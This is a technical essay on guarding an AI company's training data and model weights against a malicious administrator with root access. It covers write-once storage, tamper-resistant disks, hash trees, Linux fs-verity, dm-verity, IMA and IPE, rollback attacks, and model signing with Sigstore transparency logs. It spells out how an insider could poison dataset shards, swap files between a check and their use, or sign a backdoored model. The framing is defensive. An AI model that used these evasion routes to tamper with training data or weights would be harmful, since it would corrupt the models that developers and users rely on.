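Physical access matters most when the company owns the disks. The patent application *Method And Apparatus for Tamper-proof Write-once-read-many Computer Storage* (Sion, 2010) describes an insider who opens a storage unit, copies its contents to an identical disk with some records altered, and swaps the disks. Administrators regularly replace failed disks, so the visit would look routine. Checksums on the disk don't prevent this if the insider can get the key used to make them. Destroying the data is even easier, and TechTarget suggests keeping copies both on the company's premises and in the cloud.

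Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offer similar locks, but they handle some of these cases differently.

| | Amazon S3 | Azure Blob Storage | Google Cloud Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock that authorised users can remove | Governance mode | Unlocked retention policy | Unlocked retention policy |
| Lock that nobody can shorten | Compliance mode | Locked retention policy | Locked retention policy |
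| Hold with no end date | Legal hold | Legal hold | Object hold |
| Upload under a locked file's name | Creates a new version | Refused under a container-wide policy; creates a new version under a version-level one | Refused if the bucket doesn't keep versions |
| Deletion of the surrounding account | Deletes the locked data too | Azure refuses to delete the storage account | Google blocks deletion of the project, but an authorised user can lift the block |

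Refusing the upload is safer for a program that asks for files by name. The launch settings still need guarding, because the administrator can upload an altered shard under a new name and direct the job to it.

### Devices designed for a hostile root user

Researchers have also designed storage that a company could run itself, on the assumption that an attacker already has root. *Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) describes a storage device that treats every command from the main computer as suspect. The device carries out commands to overwrite or delete a file, but it keeps the old version for a guaranteed period, such as a month, and logs every request. An administrator can edit a file of weights or training data, but can't remove the original or the log entry until the period ends.

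The team built a working version and estimated that the protection made it less than 13% slower than similar unprotected storage. Of that, the log accounted for 1 to 3 percentage points, and most of the rest came from clearing out expired versions. They also estimated that 10 GB of history would cover more than 70 days at 143 MB of new data a day, or ten days at 1 GB a day.

Keeping old versions of the company's finished dataset would take almost no space, because nobody should be changing the shards. But if the company overwrites a 980 GB checkpoint every hour, the device accumulates about 23.5 TB of old versions a day, or roughly 700 TB a month. An attacker could also try to fill the device on purpose. Strunk and colleagues found no perfect defense against this and proposed slowing down any computer that writes suspiciously fast, so that a person has time to step in.

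The device has commands to erase history and shorten the guaranteed period, but they require a special key or a physical switch on the device, so the company has to keep both from the administrator. The company also has to trust the device's software, which is much smaller than a full operating system.

*Rootkit-Resistant Disks* (Butler, McLaughlin and McDaniel, 2008) also uses a physical key, but its disk rejects changes instead of keeping old versions. Someone plugs a USB token into the disk before writing the files to be protected. The disk labels every block written while the token is in place, and later blocks changes to them unless the same token is present. Root can't override this, because the disk's own processor makes the check.

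The team tested it with a real rootkit, which took over the running system but couldn't replace the start-up program on the disk. After a reboot the rootkit was gone. The checks added 1.4% to the running time of a test with many small files, and 2.2% to the time it took to copy an operating system to the disk. Some blocks became unusable after people deleted the protected files in them, but this wasted less than 1% of the disk.

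This would suit a dataset well. The company could write the shards with the token in place and then lock the token in a safe. The design works only if the token holder is honest and nobody physically attacks the disk, so it would fail if the administrator could open the safe or replace the disk.

*Strong WORM* (Sion, 2008) addresses an attacker with physical access. The design adds a secure coprocessor, a small computer that erases its secrets if someone tries to open its case. The coprocessor gives each new record a serial number and signs both its contents and its retention terms. An administrator who swaps a disk can't produce valid signatures for altered records, and the signed serial numbers make missing records detectable. The coprocessor also has its own clock inside the case, so changing the server's clock doesn't make a record expire.

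This makes the storage tamper-evident rather than fully tamper-resistant. An administrator can still physically destroy the records, but can't alter or remove them unnoticed before the retention period ends, provided that someone checks.

Secure coprocessors are slow, partly because a sealed case traps heat. The one in Sion's patent application ran at 266 MHz and could hash large blocks of data at no more than 24 MB per second. Hashing the company's 10 TB dataset at that speed would take about five days. Sion therefore used the coprocessor as little as possible and postponed some of its work during busy periods. The system handled more than 2,500 transactions per second. *Fighting mallory the insider* (2012), a later account of the design, applies that figure to writes and puts no limit on reads. The company would have to trust the coprocessor's manufacturer and the code running inside it.

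A smaller device can protect just the logs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers use tamper-proof logging, and the usual method is to send log entries to another machine. But *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) points out that computers often send their logs in batches, sometimes tens of seconds apart, while an attacker with root can alter the waiting entries within a few hundred milliseconds. Sending each entry separately would remove this delay but slow the computer down too much.

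Their solution is a small USB device that lets the computer add log entries but not change or delete them. Before the computer starts a program or changes a process's privileges, it waits until the log entries so far have reached the device. Entries for more frequent events, such as opening a file, arrive within 15 milliseconds. In tests with ordinary programs, the average slowdown was 6.3%.

If the administrator ran `chattr -i` on a machine with this device, the device would store the log entry before the command started. However, Ahmad and colleagues assume that the machine is honest until an outsider breaks in. The company's administrator has root from the start and could tamper with the part of the system that creates the entries. The device would keep the entries it already had, but it couldn't recover any that were never created. It was a research prototype, and Microsoft archived its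 code in August 2025.

### When the company has to delete something

The main objection to write-once storage is that companies sometimes have a duty to delete data. European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions, and a company normally has a month to respond. Some material is illegal to possess. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links, included links to over 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. The list's publisher withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following year. A company that had downloaded the pictures into compliance-mode storage could not have deleted them without closing its account.

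The duty to delete can extend to the weights. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models it had developed with users' photos.

One answer is to use short locks and keep renewing them. The company could lock its shards for 30 days and extend the date every week. If it received an erasure request, it would write a clean version of the affected shard, stop renewing the old one, and delete it when the lock expired, within a month. But a month is too long to keep illegal images, and if the administrator can stop the renewals, the lock will last only until the current period ends.

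Another option is to postpone the strictest lock. The company could put new downloads in governance mode, give a legal or security officer the bypass permission, and screen the data for illegal and personal material. It would then apply compliance mode only to the filtered shards. This protects the raw data from the administrator, and most of the material that needs deleting should turn up before the strict lock begins. Screening misses things, though, as LAION's did. If riskier material is in a separate account, the company can close that account in an emergency without destroying everything else.

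The company can also encrypt the data before locking it and keep the keys elsewhere. To delete a shard, it destroys that shard's key, so the locked file still exists but nobody can read it. This works even in compliance mode because the storage never has to change the file.

With one key per shard, deleting a single document means losing about 1 GB of text, so the company would first have to save a new copy of the rest of the shard. It could instead use one key per document. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the dataset's 2.5 trillion tokens make about 2.5 billion documents, and their 32-byte keys would total 80 GB. That is small compared with 10 TB, but the training program would need access to every key.

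The keys also become a new target, because an administrator who can destroy them can make the dataset unreadable despite the lock. If the company puts a compliance lock on the keys too, it can no longer delete anything. Someone has to be able to destroy a key, and the company can only choose who and how many people must agree.

It is also hard to prove that a key is gone. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo observe in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* that ordinary erasure programs only report success or failure, and the user has to believe them. A copy of the key in an old backup would make the data readable again. Whether unreadable data counts as erased is a legal question whose answer may vary by country and kind of material. I would be especially reluctant to rely on deleting the key to erase illegal images.

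None of these methods removes what a model has already learned from the deleted data. They deal only with the stored copies.

### What locked checkpoints cost

Checkpoints fit write-once storage fairly well, because the training program can save each one as a new file and never needs to edit it. The difficulty is their size. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, the list price of standard S3 storage has for years been $0.023 per GB per month for the first 50 TB, $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 after that. The slowest archive storage has cost about $0.001 per GB per month, but retrieval can take 12 hours or more. Locked data costs the same to store as unlocked data.

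| What the company locks | Size | Standard storage, per month | Slowest archive, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 140 GB | $3 | $0.14 |
| Training dataset | 10 TB | $230 | $10 |
| 100 full checkpoints | 98 TB | $2,200 | $100 |
| 1,000 full checkpoints | 980 TB | $21,100 | $1,000 |

These figures exclude charges for uploading and retrieving data. A company that saves a checkpoint every hour would have 1,000 of them after about six weeks, but it probably doesn't need to lock them all for long. It could keep each hourly checkpoint for a week and one a day for a year. That would leave about 42 of the 1,000 in long-term storage, for a little under $950 a month.

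A compliance lock commits the company to this monthly bill until the retention period ends, because it can't delete the files early. Locking all 1,000 checkpoints for ten years by mistake would cost about $2.5 million at these prices. Azure accepts retention periods of up to 146,000 days, or 400 years, so a typing error could in principle cost much more. An administrator with permission to set locks could also run up the bill deliberately, by uploading huge junk files and locking them for decades. In S3, the company can guard against both by setting a maximum retention period in the bucket's policy, as long as the administrator can't edit the policy.

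## Detecting changes with hashes

A write-once lock keeps the original shards intact, but the training job can still read other data, for example if the administrator points it to a different bucket. A hash check can catch this however it happens, because it tests the data that the job receives. The company hashes each shard when the filter writes it and keeps the result as the reference value. Before training, a program hashes the shard again and compares the two values.

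If the hashes match, the shard is for practical purposes the one the company recorded. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different file that matches a given hash. Older methods such as MD5 and SHA-1 are weaker because an attacker can prepare two files that share a hash. An administrator who supplied the original shard could make a harmless version and a poisoned one with the same hash, let the company record the harmless one, and later replace it with the poisoned one.

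A mismatch shows only that the data differs. The cause could be an attack, a failing disk or an honest correction that nobody recorded.

### A reference value the administrator can't change

The administrator could defeat the check by editing the list of reference values, altering a shard before anyone hashes it, or replacing the comparison program with one that always reports a match.

The filter can hash each shard in memory as it writes the shard out, to prevent edits before hashing. It should send the hashes straight to a machine on which the administrator has no account, and the comparison should run on software that the administrator can't replace. Hashing the list of hashes produces a single 64-character value, short enough to print and lock in a safe. More often, someone the company trusts signs the list so that it can be distributed with the data.

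### How long hashing takes

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to compute SHA-256 hashes for 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. Other hash methods can be much slower. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing the small language model GPT2-XL takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the method. The model's weights take up about 8.6 GB in its tests, so the slowest method processes about 0.33 GB per second.

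| Data | Size | At 2 GB per second | At 0.33 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 140 GB | 70 seconds | 7 minutes |
| One full checkpoint | 980 GB | 8 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Training dataset | 10 TB | 83 minutes | 8.4 hours |

These times are for a program that hashes everything in sequence. The shards are separate files, so 20 processor cores could check the dataset in about four minutes at the faster speed, if the storage could deliver 40 GB per second. Many storage systems are slower than that, so reading the data would take longer than hashing it.

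Even 83 minutes is a short delay before a training run that lasts weeks. But a program that needs only one small piece of a file has to hash the whole file to check that piece.

### The hash tree

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this problem by hashing the data in small blocks and then hashing the hashes. For the company's weights, treated as one 140 GB file, it works like this:

1. Divide the file into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes), which gives about 34.2 million blocks.
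2. Hash each block. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit in a 4 KB block, and the hashes fill 267,029 new blocks.
3. Hash those blocks in the same way and pack the results into 2,087 blocks.
4. Repeat the process to get 17 blocks, and then a single block.
5. Hash that last block. The result is the root hash.

The root hash is the hash at the top of the tree and is unrelated to the root account. The four levels of hash blocks take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights, and nearly all of that is in the lowest level.

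To check one block of weights, a program hashes it and compares the result with the matching entry in the lowest level of the tree. It then hashes the block that holds that entry and compares the result with the next level up, and so on to the root hash. The program hashes five 4 KB blocks in total, or 20 KB instead of 140 GB.

Suppose the administrator changes one number in the weights. The hash of the block containing that number no longer matches its entry in the tree. The administrator can correct the entry, but then the block containing that entry no longer matches its hash in the level above. They can keep making corrections all the way up, but the root hash will change. The tree can therefore be stored on a disk that the administrator controls, and the company only has to protect the 32-byte root hash.

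### Checking data at every read

Linux can build and check such trees automatically, for example with fs-verity, which works on individual files. When a program turns on fs-verity for a shard, the kernel builds the tree, stores it with the file, and makes the file's contents read-only. From then on, the kernel checks data as it reads it from disk and returns an error if a program tries to read an altered block, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page.

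Unlike the immutable flag, this mark cannot be removed with a command on ext4, a common Linux file system. The administrator can still write directly to the disk blocks that store the file, but the altered blocks will fail the check the next time the kernel reads them from the disk.

The checks slow sequential reads very little. Each block at the lowest level of the tree covers 128 blocks of data, so the kernel has usually already checked the hashes it needs. Random reads are slower.

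The company may have trouble using fs-verity on a shared cluster. The Linux kernel documentation lists support for three file systems, all of which run on a machine's own disks. Copying a protected file or restoring it from a backup also produces an unprotected file. The company could copy the shards to each training machine and turn on fs-verity there. It could also protect checkpoints with fs-verity, but only after the training program has finished writing them.

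The other tool, dm-verity, covers a whole disk or partition, so one root hash can protect all 10,000 shards along with their names and folders. Nobody can correct a shard in place, and a new version of the dataset needs a new disk image with its own root hash.

Some of dm-verity's settings weaken it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, one option logs damaged blocks but still returns them to the program that requested them. Another saves processing time by checking each block only on the first read, so it misses changes someone makes to the disk while the system is running. The company has to protect these settings as well as the root hash.

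### When root replaces the whole file

With fs-verity, nobody can write to a protected file, but root can still rename or delete it. The administrator can copy a shard, add 250 poisoned documents to the copy, delete the original and give the copy its name. If they also turn on fs-verity for the copy, every read will pass the kernel's check because the kernel compares the data with the copy's own hash tree.

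The same trick works with dm-verity if the administrator can build another disk image and substitute it for the real one. For this reason, the Linux kernel documentation claims only that fs-verity, used by itself, detects accidental corruption. Detecting an attack also requires comparing the root hash with a trusted value.

For fs-verity, the value to compare is the file digest, a hash of the root hash together with the file's size and a few other details. Including the size distinguishes the full 140 GB file from a 4 KB file containing only the top block of the tree, which would have the same root hash. The kernel can return a file's digest almost instantly, however large the file is. A training program can get the digests of all 10,000 shards, compare them with a trusted list, and start only if every digest is present and correct.

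But the training program is itself a file that root can replace. Linux has two policy systems that move part of the checking into the kernel.

Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can record files or block them. When it measures a file, it hashes the contents, adds the hash to a log and updates a value in the computer's security chip. Someone else can later check the log against a signed report from the chip, according to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* page. Measuring a poisoned dataset shard therefore leaves evidence but doesn't prevent training on it.

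IMA can also appraise files by comparing them with a hash or signature stored alongside them. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* page, this doesn't stop someone from altering a file while the system is off, but the policy can make the altered file unreadable afterwards. The company has to write a rule that requires a signature, because IMA otherwise accepts a plain hash, and the administrator could store a new hash with the altered shard. IMA can check a signature on the fs-verity digest without first hashing the whole file, as examples in the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* page show.

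The rule also has to identify which files need a signature. One method is to label them, but an administrator who edits the disk on another computer can remove the labels, and IMA will then treat the shards as ordinary files. This was one reason the developers of **Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)** chose dm-verity for their original system, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* page. With dm-verity, the labels are part of the protected disk, so removing them changes the root hash.

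An IPE rule can allow only programs from a disk with a particular dm-verity root hash, or only files with a particular fs-verity digest or a valid signature. The policy also needs a valid signature, so the administrator can't simply write a more lenient one.

IPE mainly controls which programs can run, so its use for protecting weights is limited. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it doesn't check a script passed to an interpreter, the program that carries out the script's instructions, unless the interpreter requests a check. The kernel treats the script as a file that another program reads, and weights and shards are also files of this kind. IPE can therefore ensure that the company's approved loading program is the one that runs, and that program can then check the digests. Many loading programs are Python scripts, so the company would also need a version of Python that requests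 the check.

A third option, fs-verity's built-in signature check, is a poor fit for this attacker. The administrator could use root access to add their own key to the list that the kernel trusts, then sign the poisoned shard with it. All these methods also depend on the kernel, so they need Secure Boot and lockdown to stop root from changing it.

### The gap between check and use

If a server checks the hash of the weights and then reopens the file to load them, the administrator can swap the file between those two steps. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Hashing 140 GB takes over a minute, so the administrator might also alter the beginning of the file while the server is still hashing the end.

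A safer program reads the file into memory once, then hashes and uses that copy. fs-verity and dm-verity also narrow the gap between checking and use, because they check blocks as the kernel reads them from the disk. This works even if a malicious disk returns good data for an initial check but altered data later. With fs-verity, the program should get the digest and read the data without closing the file in between, because reopening it by name may open a different file.

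Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. If the main processor checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, someone may be able to alter them on the way. Some systems load data from the disk straight into GPU memory, so the main processor never handles it. In October 2025, Spoczynski and Melara at Intel, and Gan and Ghodsi at Purdue University, both proposed checking the weights on the GPU.

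In Spoczynski and Melara's design, the GPU hashes many chunks of the model at once and combines the results in a hash tree. The program then compares the root hash with the expected value. They want the whole process to run inside a protected environment that the host's administrator can't alter, with a hardware report to prove it, but they list both as future features that depend on new Intel technology.

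The paper claims that its design cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but it bases this on estimates, not measured times. Some of the estimates don't agree well with each other. The "several minutes" given for an ordinary processor is much longer than the 36 to 72 seconds per model implied by the paper's calculation for 10,000 models. The paper also gives a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean processing more than 1,000 GB per second. By its own figures, the connection to the GPU carries only 32 GB per second, so 140 GB would take at least 4.4 seconds to arrive over one such connection.

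Their sample code also leaves the gap open. It reads the model file and hashes it on the GPU, then reads the file from disk again to load the model. An administrator could swap the file between the two reads. Their method for models too large for one GPU has a similar weakness, because it deletes each chunk from GPU memory after hashing it, so the model has to be loaded again before use.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, loads a model into GPU memory and hashes its layers there in blocks of 8 KB, so the hashes cover the copy that the GPU will use. In tests on models of up to 1.6 billion weights, Sentry was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on a workstation processor. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash method. A 269-fold speed-up would reduce 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

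The speedup with SHA-256 was smaller, at most about 30 times on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Part of the GPU's advantage also comes from the tree, which let it hash thousands of blocks at once while the CPU hashed the model from beginning to end. A tree would let a CPU use all its cores too, so the comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage somewhat.

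Hashing the layers in place needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Copying all the layers into one continuous block before hashing them doubled the memory needed, which would be a serious problem for a model that already fills its GPUs. The company's model is more than 40 times as large as any that Gan and Ghodsi tested, and its weights would have to be spread over several GPUs, each of which could hash its own share.

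Sentry detects changes made between the disk and the GPU, but Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running the check is honest. An administrator with root access could replace Sentry or change the weights in memory after the check finishes.

### An old file with a valid hash

In a rollback, an attacker leaves the contents of files unaltered but replaces the current version with an older one that was once valid. Suppose the company finds 250 poisoned documents in a shard, writes a clean version and adds its hash to a new list. If the training program accepts any list with a valid signature, the administrator can put back the old shard together with the old list. The hashes match and the signature is genuine, but the model trains on the poisoned documents. Write-once storage helps the attacker a little, because it keeps the old shard available.

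Weights have the same problem. An older release may have a weakness that the company has since fixed, such as a known way around its safety training, and the administrator can bring the weakness back by restoring the old files.

To prevent this, the company can give each list a version number and have the program reject any list with a number lower than the highest it has received. IPE uses this method for its own policies. A new policy must have a version number at least as high as that of the policy in force, according to a message from IPE's developers on the linux-audit mailing list. However, the kernel loses the number when the machine restarts. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an attacker then has a short time to load an old, insecure policy before the system loads the new one.

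The number therefore has to be stored where it survives a restart and root can't reset it, such as in a counter in a security chip or a record on another department's machine. If a new release has a fault and the company wants to go back to an older model, it can issue a new list with a higher number that contains the old model's hashes.

The list should also tie each hash to a file name. An older edition of the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page warns that the built-in signatures don't prevent someone from swapping protected files. If a program checks only that each shard has a valid signature, the administrator could replace one shard with a copy of another, or this year's weights with last year's.

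### Finding the part that changed

After a mismatch, investigators want to know what the attacker did, which a single hash of the file can't show. An ordinary hash tree can show which 4 KB blocks changed, if the company has kept the original tree, but a block number doesn't mean much to someone who works with models. If the administrator inserted text near the start of a shard, everything after it also moved, so nearly every later block will have a different hash.

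In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, Ali and Cassioli (2026) base the tree on the structure of the contents instead. For a table, they hash each cell together with its column name and row number. For a model in the common safetensors format, they hash each tensor (a named grid of numbers, such as one matrix in one layer) together with its name, shape and number type. Comparing the result with the original tree can then show exactly what changed, such as the label in row 412 or the tensor `attn.weight`.

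Ali and Cassioli changed one cell or one tensor at a time, and the system identified the right one in every trial. As they point out, this is unsurprising, because every cell and tensor has its own hash. In one harder test, they inserted a row into a table of 20 rows, and the system flagged between 12 and 16 rows in each column because the insertion renumbered every later row.

Hashing each tensor of the company's weights separately could reveal the kind of attack. A ROME edit, which changes a single matrix to plant a false fact, should alter one tensor. Further training on poisoned text or swapping in a different model would probably alter most of them. An investigator who finds only one changed tensor can examine it for a planted fact.

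The benefit for the dataset is smaller. The system treats each line of an ordinary text file as one unit, so at best it could identify the line that holds a poisoned document. Building the tree also took 3 to 30 times as long as building an ordinary one, and no test file was larger than 2 MB. At the prototype's rate of about 8,000 cells per second, computing one hash for each of the company's 2.5 billion documents would take about three and a half days, though faster software could presumably reduce this a lot.

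The root hash alone shows only that something changed, so the investigator also needs the original tree, or a clean copy to rebuild it from, to locate the change. Ali and Cassioli record the root hash on a public blockchain, where it is hard to alter later. They acknowledge that a signed list with one hash per tensor would locate a single change just as well. A list would be enough for the company, since a model of this size usually has fewer than a thousand tensors, and their hashes would fit in 32 KB.

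### Harmless changes that alter the hash

Engineers often change files for good reasons, and these changes alter the hash just as an attack would. They might convert the weights to a different file format, split them into more files, or make a lower-precision copy that runs on cheaper hardware. If the check raises an alarm every week for a harmless reason, people will start to ignore it.

The choice of what to hash can prevent some of these alarms.

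| Change to the weights | Hash of each file | Hash of each tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weights into more files | Changes | Stays the same |
| Converting the file format, with the same names and numbers | Changes | Stays the same |
| Renaming a tensor | Changes | Changes if it covers the name |
| Storing the numbers with lower precision | Changes | Changes |
| Further training | Changes | Changes for every tensor that training adjusts |

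However, the administrator can freely change anything the hash leaves out. Some older model formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. If the company hashes only the tensors, the administrator could add malicious code without changing any hashes, and the code might run before the check does. The company should convert such files to a format that holds only data, and also hash the other files that affect the model's behaviour, such as the one that defines how to split text into tokens.

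Something similar works for datasets. Gan and Ghodsi hash the decoded contents of each item rather than the stored file, so compressing an image in a different way doesn't matter as long as the picture stays exactly the same. They also use a hash that ignores the order of the items, because training programs usually shuffle their data. If h(M) is the hash of an item M, the hash of the whole dataset is

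H = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

where "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number q. (In practice, the program splits each hash into short numbers and adds these separately.) Addition gives the same total in any order. If the company removes a document, it can subtract that document's hash instead of starting again.

This has two drawbacks for the company. The program can't check the total until it has read the whole dataset, so by the time the check fails, the model has already trained on the poisoned shard. A sum is also easier to forge than an ordinary hash of the same length, because an attacker can search for a combination of altered documents whose hashes add up to the right total. To withstand a skilled attacker, a sum must be much longer than an ordinary hash, and the 64 bytes that Gan and Ghodsi use are probably too few. Checking each shard against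 its own hash before training avoids both problems.

Lower precision is harder to deal with, because the numbers really do change. Suppose the company makes a copy that stores each weight w as a whole number n between −127 and 127, multiplied by a scale s that many weights share. With s = 0.001, a weight of 0.01234 becomes n = 12, which stands for 0.012. The company could check that every weight in the copy is as close to the original as rounding allows:

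|w − s·n| ≤ s/2

If the conversion always rounds to the nearest value and the scale is correct, this check leaves almost no room for tampering. But some conversion methods deliberately round certain weights the other way to keep the model's answers closer to the original's. A check that allows for these methods has to accept errors of up to s, which gives the administrator a choice of two values for nearly every weight. With 70 billion such choices, they might be able to change the model's behaviour without failing the check.

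A stricter method is to repeat the conversion. Someone other than the administrator starts with the original weights, checks their hash, and runs the same version of the conversion program with the same settings on a separate machine. If the result has the same hash as the copy on the servers, the administrator hasn't altered that copy. This works only if the program gives exactly the same result every time. Some programs don't, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run, which can slightly change the rounding.

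The company can also avoid storing the less precise copy. Each server can load the original weights, check them against the trusted hash and convert them in memory. It must then read 140 GB at every start instead of 70 GB, but the company needs only one set of reference values for both versions.

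## Signatures, public logs and approval by more than one person

A digital signature lets the company's servers, and customers who download the model, check who vouched for a list of hashes. They can't use a printed root hash in a safe to tell whether the list is genuine. With a signature, they still have to trust the signer, who in some companies could be the administrator.

### One signature for the whole model

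The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). A program lists every file in the release with its hash, including small files such as the settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. It signs the whole list once and saves the result in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the weights.

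Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that this signature file has three layers. The innermost is the list of file names and hashes. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate or a public key. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main signing tool, the verifying program first checks the signature, then hashes the model's files again and compares the new hashes with the list.

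Signing each file separately would let someone mix files from different releases. With one signature over the list of files, the check fails even if a file is missing. Red Hat signed a small language model, deleted its settings file and ran the check again, and it reported a mismatch.

This protection covers only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and wrapper code that developers distribute with the weights. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack. The paper reports that this is rare on open model-sharing sites, where people treat such files as code that anyone may edit.

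An administrator who edits the weights and updates the list to match can't forge the original signer's signature, but they can sign the new list with their own key, and that signature will be valid. The servers must therefore accept only a particular signer's signature. Sigstore's tool has default settings for signing but none for verification, so whoever runs the check must specify whose signature to expect. The servers must also reject unsigned models, or the administrator could delete the signature file.

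### From a login to a log entry

A traditional signing key may stay in use for years, and anyone who steals it can sign in its owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source project that provides a free signing service, uses a new key for each signature and ties it to an ordinary login. Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Threat Model* describe the process:

1. The signing program creates a secret key and a matching public key.
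2. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the account. An automated job can use an identity of its own.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token, issues a short-lived certificate linking the account to the key, and records the certificate in a public log.
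4. The program signs the list of files and discards the secret key.
5. It sends the signature, the certificate and the hash of what it signed to a second public log, called Rekor, and keeps the proof that Rekor recorded them.

A server that later loads the model checks that the signature matches the key in the certificate, that Sigstore issued the certificate, and that the certificate names the expected account. It also checks the proof from the log and the time of signing. The certificate will have expired by the time the server loads the model, but this doesn't matter if the signer used it while it was valid.

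The weights never leave the company, but anyone can see in the public log that a certain account signed something. A company that wants to keep an unreleased model secret can run a private copy of Sigstore. Its own staff, perhaps including the administrator, then operate the log.

### How a log shows that nothing is missing

Rekor is a transparency log, a list that lets outsiders detect any removed or altered entry. It uses a hash tree like the one for checking files. Suppose the log has four entries with hashes A, B, C and D. If h stands for hashing two values together, the log computes

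P = h(A, B), Q = h(C, D), R₄ = h(P, Q)

The operator signs R₄ together with the number of entries and publishes this as a checkpoint. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies D and P. Anyone can compute h(C, D), hash the result with P, and check whether this gives R₄. For a log with a billion entries, the proof would need about 30 hashes, or less than 1 KB.

When two more entries arrive, with hashes E and F, the new root is

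R₆ = h(R₄, h(E, F))

Someone who kept R₄ needs only h(E, F) to confirm that the longer log still begins with the same four entries. If the operator had deleted B, hashing R₄ together with h(E, F) would not produce the new root.

However, a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, which is called a split view. The operator might send the company's servers a version that includes the administrator's altered model and send the security team one that doesn't. Each version would pass every test above, so detecting a split view requires the recipients to compare the versions they received.

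Witnesses are outside services that make this comparison. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only if the operator proves that entries have only been added to the log since then. It doesn't examine the entries, so it would sign a checkpoint that covers a poisoned model. Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, notes on its mailing list that one witness's signature shows only that this witness hasn't received a split view. Users therefore need signatures from several independent witnesses.

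The number of dishonest witnesses needed to create a split view, in which the servers and the security team see different versions of the log, depends on the signature threshold. If both require signatures from N of the same M witnesses, at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses must sign both versions, because an honest witness will sign only one. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 8, one dishonest witness could be enough. Raising the threshold to 12 increases that minimum to nine, but the log then stalls if four witnesses are offline.

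The witnesses also have to be independent in practice. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but the same Google team operates the whole network. In the calculation above, those 15 devices might count as one witness.

Sigstore lists split-view attacks among the things a compromised log could do, and relies on monitors to detect them. Google's announcement of the model-signing tool therefore overstated the protection when it said that Sigstore's public log makes these attacks "not possible". Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log in October 2025 and promised built-in witnessing "soon". Sigstore's *Releases* page lists witnessing as enabled in the software that November. The company should still check that its own verification program requires the witnesses' signatures.

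Even a correctly run log accepts entries for malicious models. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* calls transparency logs "useless without monitoring", because someone has to notice an entry that shouldn't be there. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that monitors Rekor and alerts people when someone signs something with their identity. In the running example, the alerts should go to someone other than the administrator.

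### When the signer is the attacker

If the administrator has permission to sign releases, they could plant a backdoor in the weights, log in and sign them. The servers would find a valid signature from the expected account and load the model. Sigstore acknowledges that a valid signature shows only that someone logged in to the account at that time, not that the person should have signed or that what they signed is any good.

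An attacker who can alter files before they are signed doesn't need permission to sign. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered a company's software while it was being built, and the company then signed the result and sent it to its customers. The intruders didn't need the signing key, so the attack is a better example of the danger of signing too late than of the danger of leaked keys. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, cites it as an example of leaked keys in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

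Elsewhere in the paper, CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and points out that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. If the training job signs the weights as soon as it has written them, the release engineer can check that signature before adding another.

This gets harder if the company converts the weights to a lower precision in between, because someone then has to repeat the conversion to check it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could do this for 198 of the most downloaded repositories of converted models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed, mainly because they left out details of the computer and compiler used for the conversion. Users can learn little about such a copy from a signature on the original model, and a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a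 backdoored copy.

The missing details can sometimes be recovered. Liu and Tsai tried again with four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, this time also using the precision of each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding. They reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. A company that controls its own conversions could fix these settings in advance.

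### A trace, a locked key and separate roles

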